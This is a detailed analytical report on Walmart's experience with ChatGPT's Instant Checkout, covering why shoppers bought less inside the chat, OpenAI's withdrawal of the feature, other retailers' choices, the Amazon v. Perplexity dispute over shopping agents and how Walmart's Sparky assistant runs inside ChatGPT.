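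In January, Danker had stressed incremental sales, meaning sales that Walmart would not have made otherwise, rather than conversion. He was answering a question about whether sharing revenue with AI companies would put Walmart's profit margin at risk. A randomised test could also measure incremental sales if it included a third group of people who see the same answer without Walmart's product in it. The closest figure from the WIRED interview, as relayed by PPC Land, is that ChatGPT was bringing Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. Danker attributed this partly to heavy ChatGPT users not being typical Walmart customers. If he is right, the chat could have brought Walmart sales it would otherwise have missed, even with a low conversion rate.

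The end of the pilot was another chance to measure its effect on sales, but simply comparing sales before and after would mislead, because the season and the number of ChatGPT users were also changing. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) reports the same problem with ChatGPT's links to a set of web pages. Visits to the pages under test grew 6.1-fold between January and May 2026, but visits to comparison pages grew 3.5-fold, so the tested pages outgrew them by a factor of only 1.75.

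Under the plan Danker described on 4 March, tapping any Walmart product in ChatGPT would open Sparky, whether the product had previously had a "Buy" button or a link. Walmart could then compare the two groups' conversion rates in Sparky. If the old Instant Checkout products still converted at a third of the others' rate, the products were the main cause of the gap, but if both groups converted at the same rate, the checkout was the cause. Walmart has not published that comparison.

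## Why fewer shoppers bought inside the chat

If we assume for now that the products were equally easy to sell by either route, Danker's ratio measures only the checkout. For every 30 people who bought through a link, 10 people in an equally large audience bought with the "Buy" button. Whatever caused the gap must have put people off the button more than the link. Both groups saw the product in ChatGPT, so a general dislike of shopping through a chatbot would lower both rates and could leave the ratio unchanged.

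### Five boxes instead of one

Danker's own explanation is that customers fill a Walmart basket over several days, but Instant Checkout bypassed that basket and made them pay for each item on the spot. PPC Land quotes Danker as saying that shoppers feared getting "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one".

Separate orders can also cost more. Walmart's website ships most orders of $35 or more free and charges $6.99 to ship smaller ones, except for members of its paid Walmart+ programme. Without a membership, five $10 items therefore cost $50 in one order but $84.95 in five separate orders, because the shipping fee applies to each.

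Few people would do that. A shopper is more likely to buy one item in ChatGPT while other items are still in their Walmart basket. The table assumes that the website's terms also applied in the chat and that the shopper isn't a Walmart+ member.

| Already in the Walmart basket | Bought in ChatGPT | Shipping as one order | Shipping as two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $12 | Free | $6.99 |
| $28 | $12 | Free | $13.98 |
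| $28 | $50 | Free | $6.99 |
| $50 | $50 | Free | Free |

The second row is the worst case for buying in the chat. Adding the $12 item raises the bill by $18.99 in the chat but only $5.01 on the website, where it takes the basket past $35 and removes the shipping charge.

Walmart+ members may have paid in the chat for shipping that they got free on the website, because the published checkout messages did not include a loyalty number.

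A $50 tub of protein powder ships free on its own, so buying it in the chat costs extra only if the items left in the shopper's basket are worth less than $35, as in the third row. Shipping charges can't explain why shoppers with an empty basket, or one worth $35 or more, didn't buy the tub in the chat. A dislike of extra boxes might explain it for shoppers with the fuller basket, but that is Danker's interpretation of what customers were thinking, and sales figures alone can't confirm it.

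Walmart could check how much the one-item limit mattered by counting the products in each order that came through a link. If 15 of the 30 link buyers ordered only the product they had clicked on, they might have ordered it in the chat just as readily. The limit would then account for at most 15 of the 20 missing buyers. If nearly all 30 ordered several products, the limit could account for all 20. Walmart hasn't published the count.

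### The television without its cable

Instant Checkout did not suggest accessories, such as a cable for a television. That was a fault, but it does little to explain the conversion rate, because someone who buys a television and forgets the cable still counts as a buyer. The omission leads instead to a smaller order, an annoyed customer and perhaps a return.

The missing cable lowers the conversion rate only if the shopper thinks of it before paying and leaves to buy both items elsewhere. Careful television buyers may well do that, but they can't have lowered the in-chat rate, because Walmart sold televisions only through links.

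The same problem could have affected goods that Walmart did sell in the chat, such as a drill without bits. Yet automotive goods, hardware and tools, which often need accessories, were among the five categories that made up more than half of in-chat orders. A large share of orders doesn't prove a high conversion rate, but it would be surprising if missing accessories were driving many people away. The missing cable better explains why Walmart disliked Instant Checkout than why shoppers did, since Walmart lost the extra sale.

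### Typing in details that Walmart already had

A regular Walmart customer has an address and a card saved on Walmart's website. In ChatGPT, the same customer had to give OpenAI a delivery address and, without a card already saved there, payment details. Customers who noticed that they could skip these steps on Walmart's website had a reason to buy there instead.

Two surveys show that small obstacles at checkout lose sales, though neither singles out chatbots. In Shopify's *Global Holiday Retail Report 2025* (2025), 48% of respondents said they had abandoned a purchase in the past year because of a complicated checkout. PYMNTS's *43% of Consumers See Digital Wallets in Their AI Shopping Future* uses a June 2026 survey of 2,179 US adults to estimate that nearly 56 million people had abandoned an online basket in the previous 30 days because their preferred way to pay was missing. Shopify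 sells checkout software, and PayPal, which collaborated on the PYMNTS report, sells a digital wallet. But a link to Walmart's website can lead to obstacles too, such as a forgotten password.

Walmart could check this explanation in two ways. Shoppers mostly had to type in their details only once, so people making a second purchase in ChatGPT should have been much more willing to use the button. People new to Walmart had no saved details there, so they had to type everything in whether they bought in the chat or through a link. If they also bought at three times the rate through links, retyping wasn't the main problem.

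### Letting a chatbot handle the money

PPC Land interpreted Walmart's figure as a sign of distrust. On this view, shoppers who click through to Walmart find a familiar page and a full basket more reassuring than a payment form inside a chatbot.

The most detailed survey on the question is PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which asked 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 what they would let an AI agent do. Support fell as the task got closer to the money:

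- 56% would let an agent search for and compare products.
- 44% would let it start a purchase that they then approved.
- 35% would give it access to their saved payment details.
- 6% would give it full autonomy.

For a $300 purchase, 52% didn't want AI involved even in choosing the payment method. Visa's merchant services business commissioned the survey, though PYMNTS kept editorial control. Visa runs a payment system, so it has an interest in the conclusion that merchants should build AI shopping on existing ones.

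The similarity between the 35% and Danker's ratio is probably a coincidence. If only 35% of the 30 link buyers had been willing to give ChatGPT their payment details, 10 or 11 would have bought in the chat, and distrust would explain the entire gap. But the survey covered AI agents in general, and people who already shop with ChatGPT are presumably more trusting than the average adult. And distrust could explain the entire gap only if the one-item limit had no effect.

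Shopify's *2026 Global Holiday Retail Report* (2026) surveyed 18,000 consumers in nine markets and asked separately about two ideas that other surveys combine. It asked whether people were comfortable letting AI build their cart "as long as they complete the purchase", and whether they trusted AI to make the purchase for them. Far fewer agreed to the second. Shopify has a commercial interest in the subject, and the report promotes its service for making product data readable to AI shopping tools.

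Instant Checkout was closer to Shopify's first description, because the shopper chose the product and confirmed the order, and ChatGPT could never buy from Walmart on its own. Surveys about AI that does buy on its own therefore exaggerate the reluctance Walmart faced. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase autonomously, even within limits they had set.

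Georgia CEO's *Only 17% of Consumers Trust AI Enough to Complete a Purchase* (2026) reports even less favorable results from a survey question that fits Instant Checkout better. The survey covered 4,500 people who shop on online marketplaces in the United States and four European countries. About 37% had started a purchase through an AI assistant, but only 17% felt comfortable completing one through AI. ChannelEngine, which ran the survey, sells software to companies that trade on marketplaces, where most of these shoppers would otherwise buy.

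Other surveys found shoppers more willing to let AI buy for them. Chain Store Age's *Artificial intelligence becomes mainstream shopping tool* reports that 80% of American respondents to a survey by Omnisend, a marketing software company, would be comfortable letting AI handle transactions. It also reports that 38% said they had already bought something directly inside ChatGPT. That figure is hard to believe because so few merchants offered Instant Checkout. Many of these people had probably followed a link and paid on a shop's website. *Retail in 2026*, by the payments company Adyen, found that 51% of shoppers were open to AI handling the entire process.

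A result in PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* is a bigger problem for the trust explanation. More than half of the people who use dedicated AI platforms preferred to complete purchases there rather than on a merchant's site, and these people are the most likely to have seen a "Buy" button. The share of willing shoppers runs from 17% to 80% depending on who asks and how, so surveys can't show how many of the 20 missing buyers left out of distrust. Surveys also record what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do when they shop.

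Shoppers had sensible reasons to hesitate. In Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026), Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya said that responsibility for fraud and unintended purchases was "wide open right now", with companies negotiating it between themselves. Walmart was responsible for refunds under Instant Checkout, but shoppers may not have known that. Forrester's respondents expected the AI platform to be responsible for an agent's mistakes. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* suggests that people care more about being able to supervise and reverse a purchase than about the technology, which may be why they favour assistants from banks and card networks.

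Some of the distrust may have little to do with AI. Meta phased out payment inside Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites, saying this gave businesses more control. If people are wary of paying anywhere except the shop itself, they would be wary of paying in a chatbot too.

Comparing ChatGPT's paying subscribers with free users could help show whether fewer shoppers bought inside the chat because they didn't trust OpenAI with a card or didn't want to retype its details. Subscribers already trusted OpenAI with a card and didn't have to enter it again. If the gap in purchases between the in-chat button and the link was just as wide for subscribers as for free users, neither reason can explain much of it.

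### Research without a purchase

Many people who ask ChatGPT about products aren't ready to buy. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) reports that nearly 50 million American adults begin their product research with AI. Among people who used AI for such research, 83% said it had changed at least one decision, such as the brand, price or retailer. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Will the 2026 Shopping Season Go Agentic?* (2026) reports that 59% of AI-assisted purchases are completed at Amazon, although some of those shoppers will have used Amazon's own assistant.

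This doesn't explain the gap by itself, because people doing research saw links as well as buttons. But the button is useful only to shoppers who have already decided to buy, while a link helps undecided shoppers by taking them to a page with reviews and more pictures, and to a basket where they can save the product for later.

Evidence from Amazon suggests that chatting doesn't in itself stop people from buying. Analyst Andrew Lipsman's *Agentic Commerce Reality Check(mate)* cites figures from the data company Sensor Tower on Rufus, the assistant inside Amazon's shop. About 21% of all Amazon sessions end in a purchase. The rate is 35% for sessions with one to three questions to Rufus, 47% with four to ten, and 58% with eleven or more. There is an obvious selection effect, since people who ask many questions about a product are usually already interested in buying it. Still, these shoppers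 bought after long chats, in a shop where they had their usual basket and account.

If fewer shoppers bought inside the chat because they were using it for product research, many who ignored the checkout button should have bought the same product from Walmart soon afterwards. Checking this would require matching OpenAI's records of who saw a product with Walmart's records of who bought it.

### Lipsman's case against shopping agents

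Before Walmart sold anything in ChatGPT, Lipsman had argued that consumers wouldn't want this kind of shopping. PPC Land's *Skepticism grows over AI shopping agents as ChatGPT checkout launches* dates his analysis to 6 October 2025, a week after Instant Checkout opened. His *Agentic Commerce is a Collective Hallucination* gives eight reasons to doubt that agents will take over shopping, several of them about what shoppers want.

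Lipsman's best argument is that an agent saves too little effort on simple purchases to matter, and is more likely to choose badly on complicated ones, such as a sofa or a suit, where the shopper also has more to lose. He was unimpressed by a demonstration in which an agent bought a book that he could have ordered himself in a minute. Even with groceries, which seem to fall in between, an agent that plans a family's meals lacks information about what is already in the fridge, such as a full gallon of milk.

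He also argues that people like to see the options before they choose. Google's home page once had an "I'm Feeling Lucky" button that went straight to the top result. Fewer than 1% of users chose it, although they could leave a bad result by clicking the back button. Shoppers who buy the wrong thing have spent money and have to make a trip to return it, and they already send back roughly a quarter of the clothes they buy online.

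To buy through an agent, a shopper has to know how to use it, trust it with money and think the purchase worth delegating, and then the agent has to get everything right. These conditions aren't independent, since a person who trusts an agent with money has probably already learned to use one. That weakens another argument for why fewer shoppers bought inside the chat, which is based on multiplying the probabilities of the conditions. If there were ten, each 80% likely and independent, the chance that all of them hold would be only about 11%. The same method would make ordinary online shopping look improbable, since it also depends on many things going right.

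Lipsman also argues that retailers have little reason to let outside agents in, because they want to keep their customer relationships and advertising income. He says Amazon and Shopify, which together account for more than half of US online sales, were blocking agents. That was only partly true of Shopify, which had agreed to bring its merchants into Instant Checkout. He also lists earlier predictions that failed, including that people would shop by voice through Amazon's Echo speakers.

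Lipsman criticises the idea of an agent that handles the whole purchase. If a person keeps stepping in to approve things, he says, the process "is not really agentic at all". By that definition Instant Checkout was never agentic commerce, and its results can't show whether people would accept an agent that was. Lipsman's later essay nevertheless counts Walmart's experience in his favour. The dilemma still applies to Instant Checkout, though. For a simple product, the "Buy" button saved a shopper perhaps a minute compared with a link, a small benefit next to a second box and a shipping charge.

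The strongest reply is that AI can change shopping even if it never completes a purchase. Kiri Masters, who debated Lipsman at the Digital Shelf Summit in Atlanta, argues that chatbots send people straight to product pages, so they skip the searching and browsing where retailers sell advertising. She also thinks enthusiasts who automate their grocery shopping today are an early sign of what others will do. According to Lipsman, Masters accepts that the industry exaggerates how soon the disruption will come. Lipsman answers that Google has always sent shoppers to product pages, and that AI tools supply only about 0.6% of referrals to top retailers' sites.

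Masters makes the stronger argument about influence, since most people who research with AI say it changed what they bought or where. AI can have this influence even with a small share of referrals, because a person can take ChatGPT's advice and then open the Amazon app. But in her reply the shopper still makes the purchase, and Lipsman is right that people have shown little wish to give up that step.

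### What a better checkout could fix

The one-item limit, the split basket, the missing accessories and the retyped details were all design faults. A checkout connected to the customer's Walmart account and basket could fix them, and Walmart chose to do this by keeping one basket across the chat, the app and the website. With one basket, the shopper would get free delivery wherever the last column of the shipping table shows a charge.

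The split basket is probably the most important of these faults, because it affected the button but not the link and could cost shoppers money. Missing accessories probably had the least effect on the conversion rate, though they may have affected the size of orders.

Walmart can fix only part of this distrust. If it takes the payment itself, shoppers don't have to give OpenAI a card, and clear approval and cancellation steps would meet some of the conditions respondents set in the PYMNTS Intelligence survey. But 31% of the survey's American respondents said no conditions would make them comfortable with an AI agent buying for them. Some of them might still use a chat where they pay Walmart themselves, and the rest will want the website.

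A checkout can't make someone want a stain remover when they only wanted to know whether vinegar works. At most, it can save the product in their basket in case the vinegar fails. A better checkout also wouldn't remove whatever part of the gap came from the choice of products.

Walmart's replacement changed the basket, login, payment and assistant at the same time, so even if conversion rose sharply, it would be unclear which of the old faults had lost Walmart the most buyers.

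## March 2026: OpenAI withdraws Instant Checkout and retailers divide

OpenAI had already announced that it was moving away from Instant Checkout when WIRED published Walmart's conversion figure on 18 March 2026. Many readers still saw the story presented as Walmart leaving OpenAI.

### The order of events

The first public sign of trouble came on 3 March, when Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told Morgan Stanley's investor conference that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. The count included merchants on ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI had promised more than a million Shopify merchants five months earlier.

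Danker spoke at the same conference the following evening. An analyst asked whether shopping inside ChatGPT was cutting Walmart off from its own customers. Danker replied that the existing checkout was "the most rudimentary version of that experience" and "a very temporary moment in time". In Walmart's transcript, he gives no conversion rate and never mentions disappointing sales.

In the same week, The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout and moving payment into merchants' own apps. An OpenAI spokesperson soon confirmed this, saying "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps" in a statement that Digital Commerce 360 (2026) published on 6 March. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*, The Information reported on 11 March that OpenAI was now concentrating on retailers' ChatGPT apps, and a spokesperson said this would give merchants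 more control.

The WIRED interview came a week after that. OpenAI published its own explanation only on 24 March, the day Walmart's app opened.

The exact end date is less clear. *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, dates the removal to 4 March for Shopify merchants and other retailers alike. But that same evening Danker described the old checkout as what people were seeing "today", and said it would be gone within a month. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners even after the company's post of 24 March. So OpenAI seems to have phased the feature out over several weeks, and Walmart's last order through it was probably between 4 March and early April.

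### Who ended what

Albu's headline says Walmart dropped OpenAI's checkout, although the article notes that OpenAI was phasing the feature out. A day later, MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI, which is also only partly right.

OpenAI ended Instant Checkout as a product. Walmart could not remove it for Etsy or Shopify's merchants, and OpenAI confirmed the change 12 days before Danker's figure appeared.

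Walmart had already decided to replace the checkout. Danker would hardly have promised investors a replacement within a month unless work on it was well advanced, and Sparky could not run inside ChatGPT without OpenAI's agreement. Danker credited OpenAI with choosing to move quickly to a system that Walmart had long favoured. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) also describes the decision as a joint one between merchants and OpenAI. Mishra (2026) relays a similar account from CNBC in *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*.

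Walmart doesn't appear to have been in a hurry to leave Instant Checkout, which fits the companies' friendly account of the change fairly well. Both had reasons to make it sound friendly, since Walmart wanted a place in ChatGPT for its app and OpenAI wanted to keep the world's largest retailer. But the product feed let a merchant turn off checkout for any item and use links instead, which by Walmart's own figures converted three times as well, and Walmart apparently kept the checkout running until Sparky was nearly ready. It may have done so because it had a contract to honour or feared a lower place in ChatGPT's ranking.

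Walmart kept OpenAI as a partner. OpenAI's post of 24 March presents the new Walmart app as its main example of a deeper integration and includes an approving quotation from Danker.

It is less clear whether Walmart's poor results led OpenAI to withdraw Instant Checkout. Neither company has publicly said they did. OpenAI could see every participating merchant's sales, and Walmart's presumably mattered a lot because of the retailer's size.

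### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI gave up its commission on purchases in the chat, at least until it returned to payments in November 2026. It also abandoned the multi-item carts it had promised at launch. It probably lost access to much of the information it had been collecting about completed orders too, because it doesn't process orders that shoppers pay for on a retailer's website. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* points out that this change makes ChatGPT a source of referrals, as search engines have always been.

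OpenAI kept the shopping features that come before payment. It extended ACP, the standard behind Instant Checkout, so merchants could send product data and promotions for ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI listed Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair as already taking part. A retailer could easily agree to send product data but refuse to let ChatGPT take orders, which is a much bigger commitment.

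### The reasons OpenAI gave, and the reasons others gave

OpenAI's official reason, given in its post, is that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked "the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". The post doesn't define flexibility, but the preceding sentence is about giving merchants options for turning shoppers into buyers, so the word probably refers to merchants' freedom to run their own checkout. OpenAI also stressed that people increasingly start their shopping in ChatGPT to explore and compare, but did not mention weak sales.

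A person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI's staff had realised people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. The source is anonymous, but Walmart's and Etsy's later statements about their sales support the claim.

A second reported problem was that, as of February, OpenAI had not yet set up systems to collect and remit state sales taxes, according to reporting by The Information cited in the newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026). OpenAI's documents made the merchant responsible for sales tax, but OpenAI may have feared that states would treat ChatGPT as a marketplace. US states require many online marketplaces to collect tax on the sales they arrange, whatever they have agreed with their sellers. OpenAI would then have needed its own tax system, and the problem would have grown with every small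 shop that joined.

Tax may also help explain why so few Shopify merchants were live. With only a dozen selling, low sales through Shopify are weak evidence of whether shoppers liked the checkout. The results from Walmart and Etsy are better evidence because both offered large catalogues.

Retailers and their advisers mostly blamed missing features and a loss of control. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer had told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would not be ready until it had live stock levels, coupons, promotions, customer data, loyalty schemes and store pickup. Modern Retail concluded that it never reached that point. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research company Circana, said a retailer wants to show customers its other products, and becomes a mere supplier of commodities if somebody else controls the visit. That objection would apply even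 if shoppers had been happy with the "Buy" button.

Forrester's suggestion about Amazon is more speculative. On 27 February, days before the withdrawal became public, OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. Forrester linked the two events and argued that the two companies might now dominate AI shopping. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI had many other reasons to withdraw, and Danker's remarks imply that work on Walmart's replacement began before the investment was announced. Amazon's later conduct doesn't fit a shopping alliance very well either. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block shopping agents from OpenAI and Google.

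### Meta's earlier retreat

OpenAI returned checkout to merchants, as Meta had done in 2025 when it dropped payment inside Facebook and Instagram. Both companies had tried to keep their large audiences on their own pages through payment.

The comparison with Meta has limits. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it still gets paid when a shopper leaves Instagram for a shop's website, whereas OpenAI's fee depended on the sale taking place in the chat. OpenAI also gave up after about five months, while Meta had spent years on its version. Someone scrolling through Instagram may have no product in mind, but a person who asks ChatGPT for a protein powder has at least expressed interest in one. Meta's experience is therefore a reasonable warning that retailers want their checkout back, but weaker evidence of how ChatGPT's users would respond to a better checkout in the chat.

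### What other retailers chose

Most of the retailers that spoke publicly in March wanted to appear in chatbots and take the payment themselves. Gap was the main exception.

| Seller | Choice in spring 2026 | Where the shopper pays |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Its assistant Sparky inside ChatGPT, with Gemini to follow | Walmart's own system |
| Etsy | Links from ChatGPT, with an app in development | Etsy |
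| Shopify merchants | Products listed in ChatGPT by default | The merchant's shop, in a browser window inside ChatGPT |
| Target | Its own ChatGPT app, and product data sent to OpenAI | Target's own system |
| Sephora | A ChatGPT app with beauty advice and loyalty rewards | Sephora's site, with payment in the app planned |
| Gap | Direct sales in Gemini and Google's AI search | Inside Google's services |

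Millions of Etsy items had been available through Instant Checkout, but a spokesperson told Modern Retail that they didn't bring in a large volume of sales. Many Etsy shoppers want one particular item, such as a vase or keychain, so the limit of one item per purchase should have bothered them less than it bothered Walmart shoppers. This suggests that the limit was not the checkout's only problem. But Etsy did not disclose a conversion rate or how the checkout compared with links, and low sales could mean that ChatGPT showed its products to few people. Etsy said that ChatGPT was sending it useful traffic.

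Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reported that Shopify emailed merchants on 11 March to say buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". This seemed to contradict OpenAI's retreat. OpenAI then explained, according to Digiday, that shoppers would find the products in ChatGPT but would not pay through Instant Checkout. Instead, ChatGPT opens the merchant's own online shop in a browser window within the app. The shopper stays in ChatGPT, but the merchant runs the page, the basket and the payment.

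The change suited Shopify. Finkelstein had told the March conference that a checkout involves far more than payment, including subscriptions, stock, shipping, taxes and merchandising. Shopify sells merchants the software for all this, so it had a strong interest in keeping the checkout. The new arrangement also removed the need to connect merchants one at a time. Three weeks earlier, a dozen shops had been selling in ChatGPT. Shopify now said millions were open for business there, but that figure counts shops whose products can appear, whether or not they are selling.

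Target announced its own ChatGPT app in time for the 2025 holidays, when Walmart was just starting its Instant Checkout pilot. Lowe's and the grocery delivery company Instacart also had ChatGPT apps by March, and both sent shoppers to their own websites to pay. Instacart told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders began with AI agents. Chandhu Nair, who oversees stores and AI at Lowe's, didn't expect an immediate lift in sales and thought the industry was overstating how fast shoppers would change.

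Gap, by contrast, announced on the day OpenAI published its post that people would be able to buy its clothes directly in Gemini through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard from Google and a group of retailers. The feature was still in trials, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* (2026), which limited its value as what Axios called an early test of whether shoppers would come to accept paying in a chat. Gap's chief technology officer told CNBC that UCP gives merchants more control over the shopping experience than ACP does.

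There was some basis for this. Five days earlier, Google had added to UCP a shopping cart for AI agents, access to product catalogues and a way to link loyalty accounts. The lack of a cart and the lack of an account were two of the main faults of Walmart's pilot. If Gap's shoppers buy in Gemini, that would suggest Instant Checkout failed because of its design. If they don't, distrust of paying in a chatbot becomes a more likely explanation, though concerns about fit and returns could also deter people from buying clothes this way.

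### Amazon v. Perplexity

All of these retailers had agreed to take part, but Amazon's dispute is about AI agents that shop on its website for users without its agreement. One such agent is built into Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, and works without a product feed from Amazon. Late in 2025 Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and Perplexity accused it of bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

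Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, the month Walmart's pilot began. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* (2026), Amazon complained that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. Amazon also argued that it had to filter out ad views by AI agents before charging advertisers. On appeal, Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertising (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

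In March 2026 Judge Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. By 17 March the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

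On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon when Comet does the shopping, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The court held that the user does, with the tool's help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that no appeals court had decided this before. If the court had held that Perplexity was accessing the site, Amazon could have sent it a letter withdrawing permission, and every later visit might have broken the law. Under the ruling, such a letter has much less effect, because customers are allowed to use their own accounts.

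The court reached the same view of a similar California law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to stop Comet.

The ruling was a limited victory for shopping agents. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, note that the court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. The case went back to the district court, and Amazon was not ordered to give agents access. Ropes & Gray says the ruling depends on the facts of this particular tool.

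On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI agent from Meta that shops on other companies' sites. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, in which it accuses the company of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The new approach makes sense after the August ruling. If the customer is the one visiting Amazon, the obvious thing to cite is the customer's own agreement with Amazon, and the warning that Muse's users now see cites it.

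Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it seems to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said they should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Instant Checkout would have met that standard, because merchants had to apply for it and could choose which products to sell.

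### Why Walmart could leave the door open

Walmart said it would not block agents. It had less to lose and more to gain than Amazon from letting them in. Amazon can turn agents away and expect many of their users to shop there anyway, since most AI-assisted purchases already end at Amazon. Walmart can't count on that, and Danker had told investors that ChatGPT brought in sales of things people didn't usually buy from Walmart online.

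Other retailers have chosen policies in between, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, the company behind Coach handbags, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout.

Walmart and Amazon both want to decide what the customer sees. Amazon keeps outside agents off its site, while Walmart plans to reach customers through ChatGPT or Gemini and then have Sparky take over. An agent like Comet or Muse could upset this plan by using Walmart's ordinary website without opening Sparky. Danker didn't seem very worried in March. He called fully automatic buying "robotic commerce" and expected people to use it for chores such as replacing laundry detergent, but not for most of their shopping, because they enjoy choosing.

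## Spring 2026: how Sparky runs inside ChatGPT and Gemini

Walmart launched Sparky in its own app on 6 June 2025, behind an "Ask Sparky" button, nine months before moving it into ChatGPT. According to Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025), it could find products in every category, answer questions about them, compare them and summarize their reviews. It could also look up information beyond Walmart's products, so a customer could ask which teams were playing that night and get a jersey to match, or check the beach weather and get an outfit.

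Walmart also promised that Sparky would soon reorder goods, book services and accept pictures, sound and video as well as text, according to Customer Experience Dive. When Walmart presented its AI plans in New York seven weeks after the launch, Sparky still only answered questions and made suggestions, according to *Walmart—yes, Walmart—says AI agents are its future* (Del Rey, 2025). Walmart wanted it to put together a weekly order of essentials based on a customer's habits and place the order once the customer approved. Walmart also wanted it to fill a basket for a party, given the theme, number of guests and budget.

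### The models behind the assistant

Sparky routes questions among a mix of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and models specific to retail. Comparing the battery life of two drills mostly requires product data, while suggesting what to take on a first camping trip requires general knowledge and some planning. A large model could answer both questions, but a small one is usually faster and cheaper for simple questions. A question sent to the wrong model may get a poor answer even when another model would have handled it well.

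Walmart hadn't disclosed which large language model Sparky mainly relies on, according to eWeek's February 2026 article *Walmart*. eWeek thought Sparky might still use a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Del Rey describes Sparky as one of four "super agents" at Walmart that divide larger jobs among more specialised agents. For a party order, one agent might choose the food while another checks what can arrive by Saturday. The other three super agents serve Walmart's employees, its software developers, and the companies that sell through it.

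Danker has admitted that Sparky was slow and that some of its answers were weak. Slowness matters even more in ChatGPT, where a shopper waits first for OpenAI's model to select Walmart's app and then for Walmart's computers to reply. In May 2026 Walmart's new chief executive, John Furner, said that investment in AI had raised Sparky's "intelligence and response quality" by 40% that year, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Walmart measured quality.

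### How ChatGPT opens a retailer's app

OpenAI's *Apps SDK*, the manual for companies that build apps for ChatGPT, explains how an assistant like Sparky can run there. It covers apps in general, so Walmart's app may differ in some details.

The retailer builds a server and a set of screens. The server provides ChatGPT with tools that each do one job, such as searching the catalogue or changing a basket, and the screens display the results. ChatGPT's own model decides when to use a tool.

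ChatGPT and the server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. As OpenAI's *What is MCP?* explains, the server first sends a list of its tools and the inputs each one accepts. When a tool fits the user's request, ChatGPT fills in the inputs and calls it. The server runs the tool and returns the result, along with an interface for displaying it if the tool has one.

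Under the plan Danker described in March, Sparky opens when a ChatGPT user taps a product that Walmart sells. For example, a parent might ask ChatGPT for a birthday present for a nine-year-old and tap one of the board games it suggests. The Instacart app opens differently. In OpenAI's announcement of that app, a user asks for help buying apple pie ingredients "on Instacart", and ChatGPT also suggests the app when people mention recipes or meal ideas.

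Walmart has little control over when ChatGPT suggests its app. OpenAI's rules forbid tool descriptions that disparage other apps, tell the model to prefer their own app, or encourage its use for things the user didn't ask for, so Walmart can't describe its search tool as the best place to buy presents. But OpenAI may give more exposure to apps that are useful and popular, so Walmart could lose some of its audience if Sparky is slow or unhelpful.

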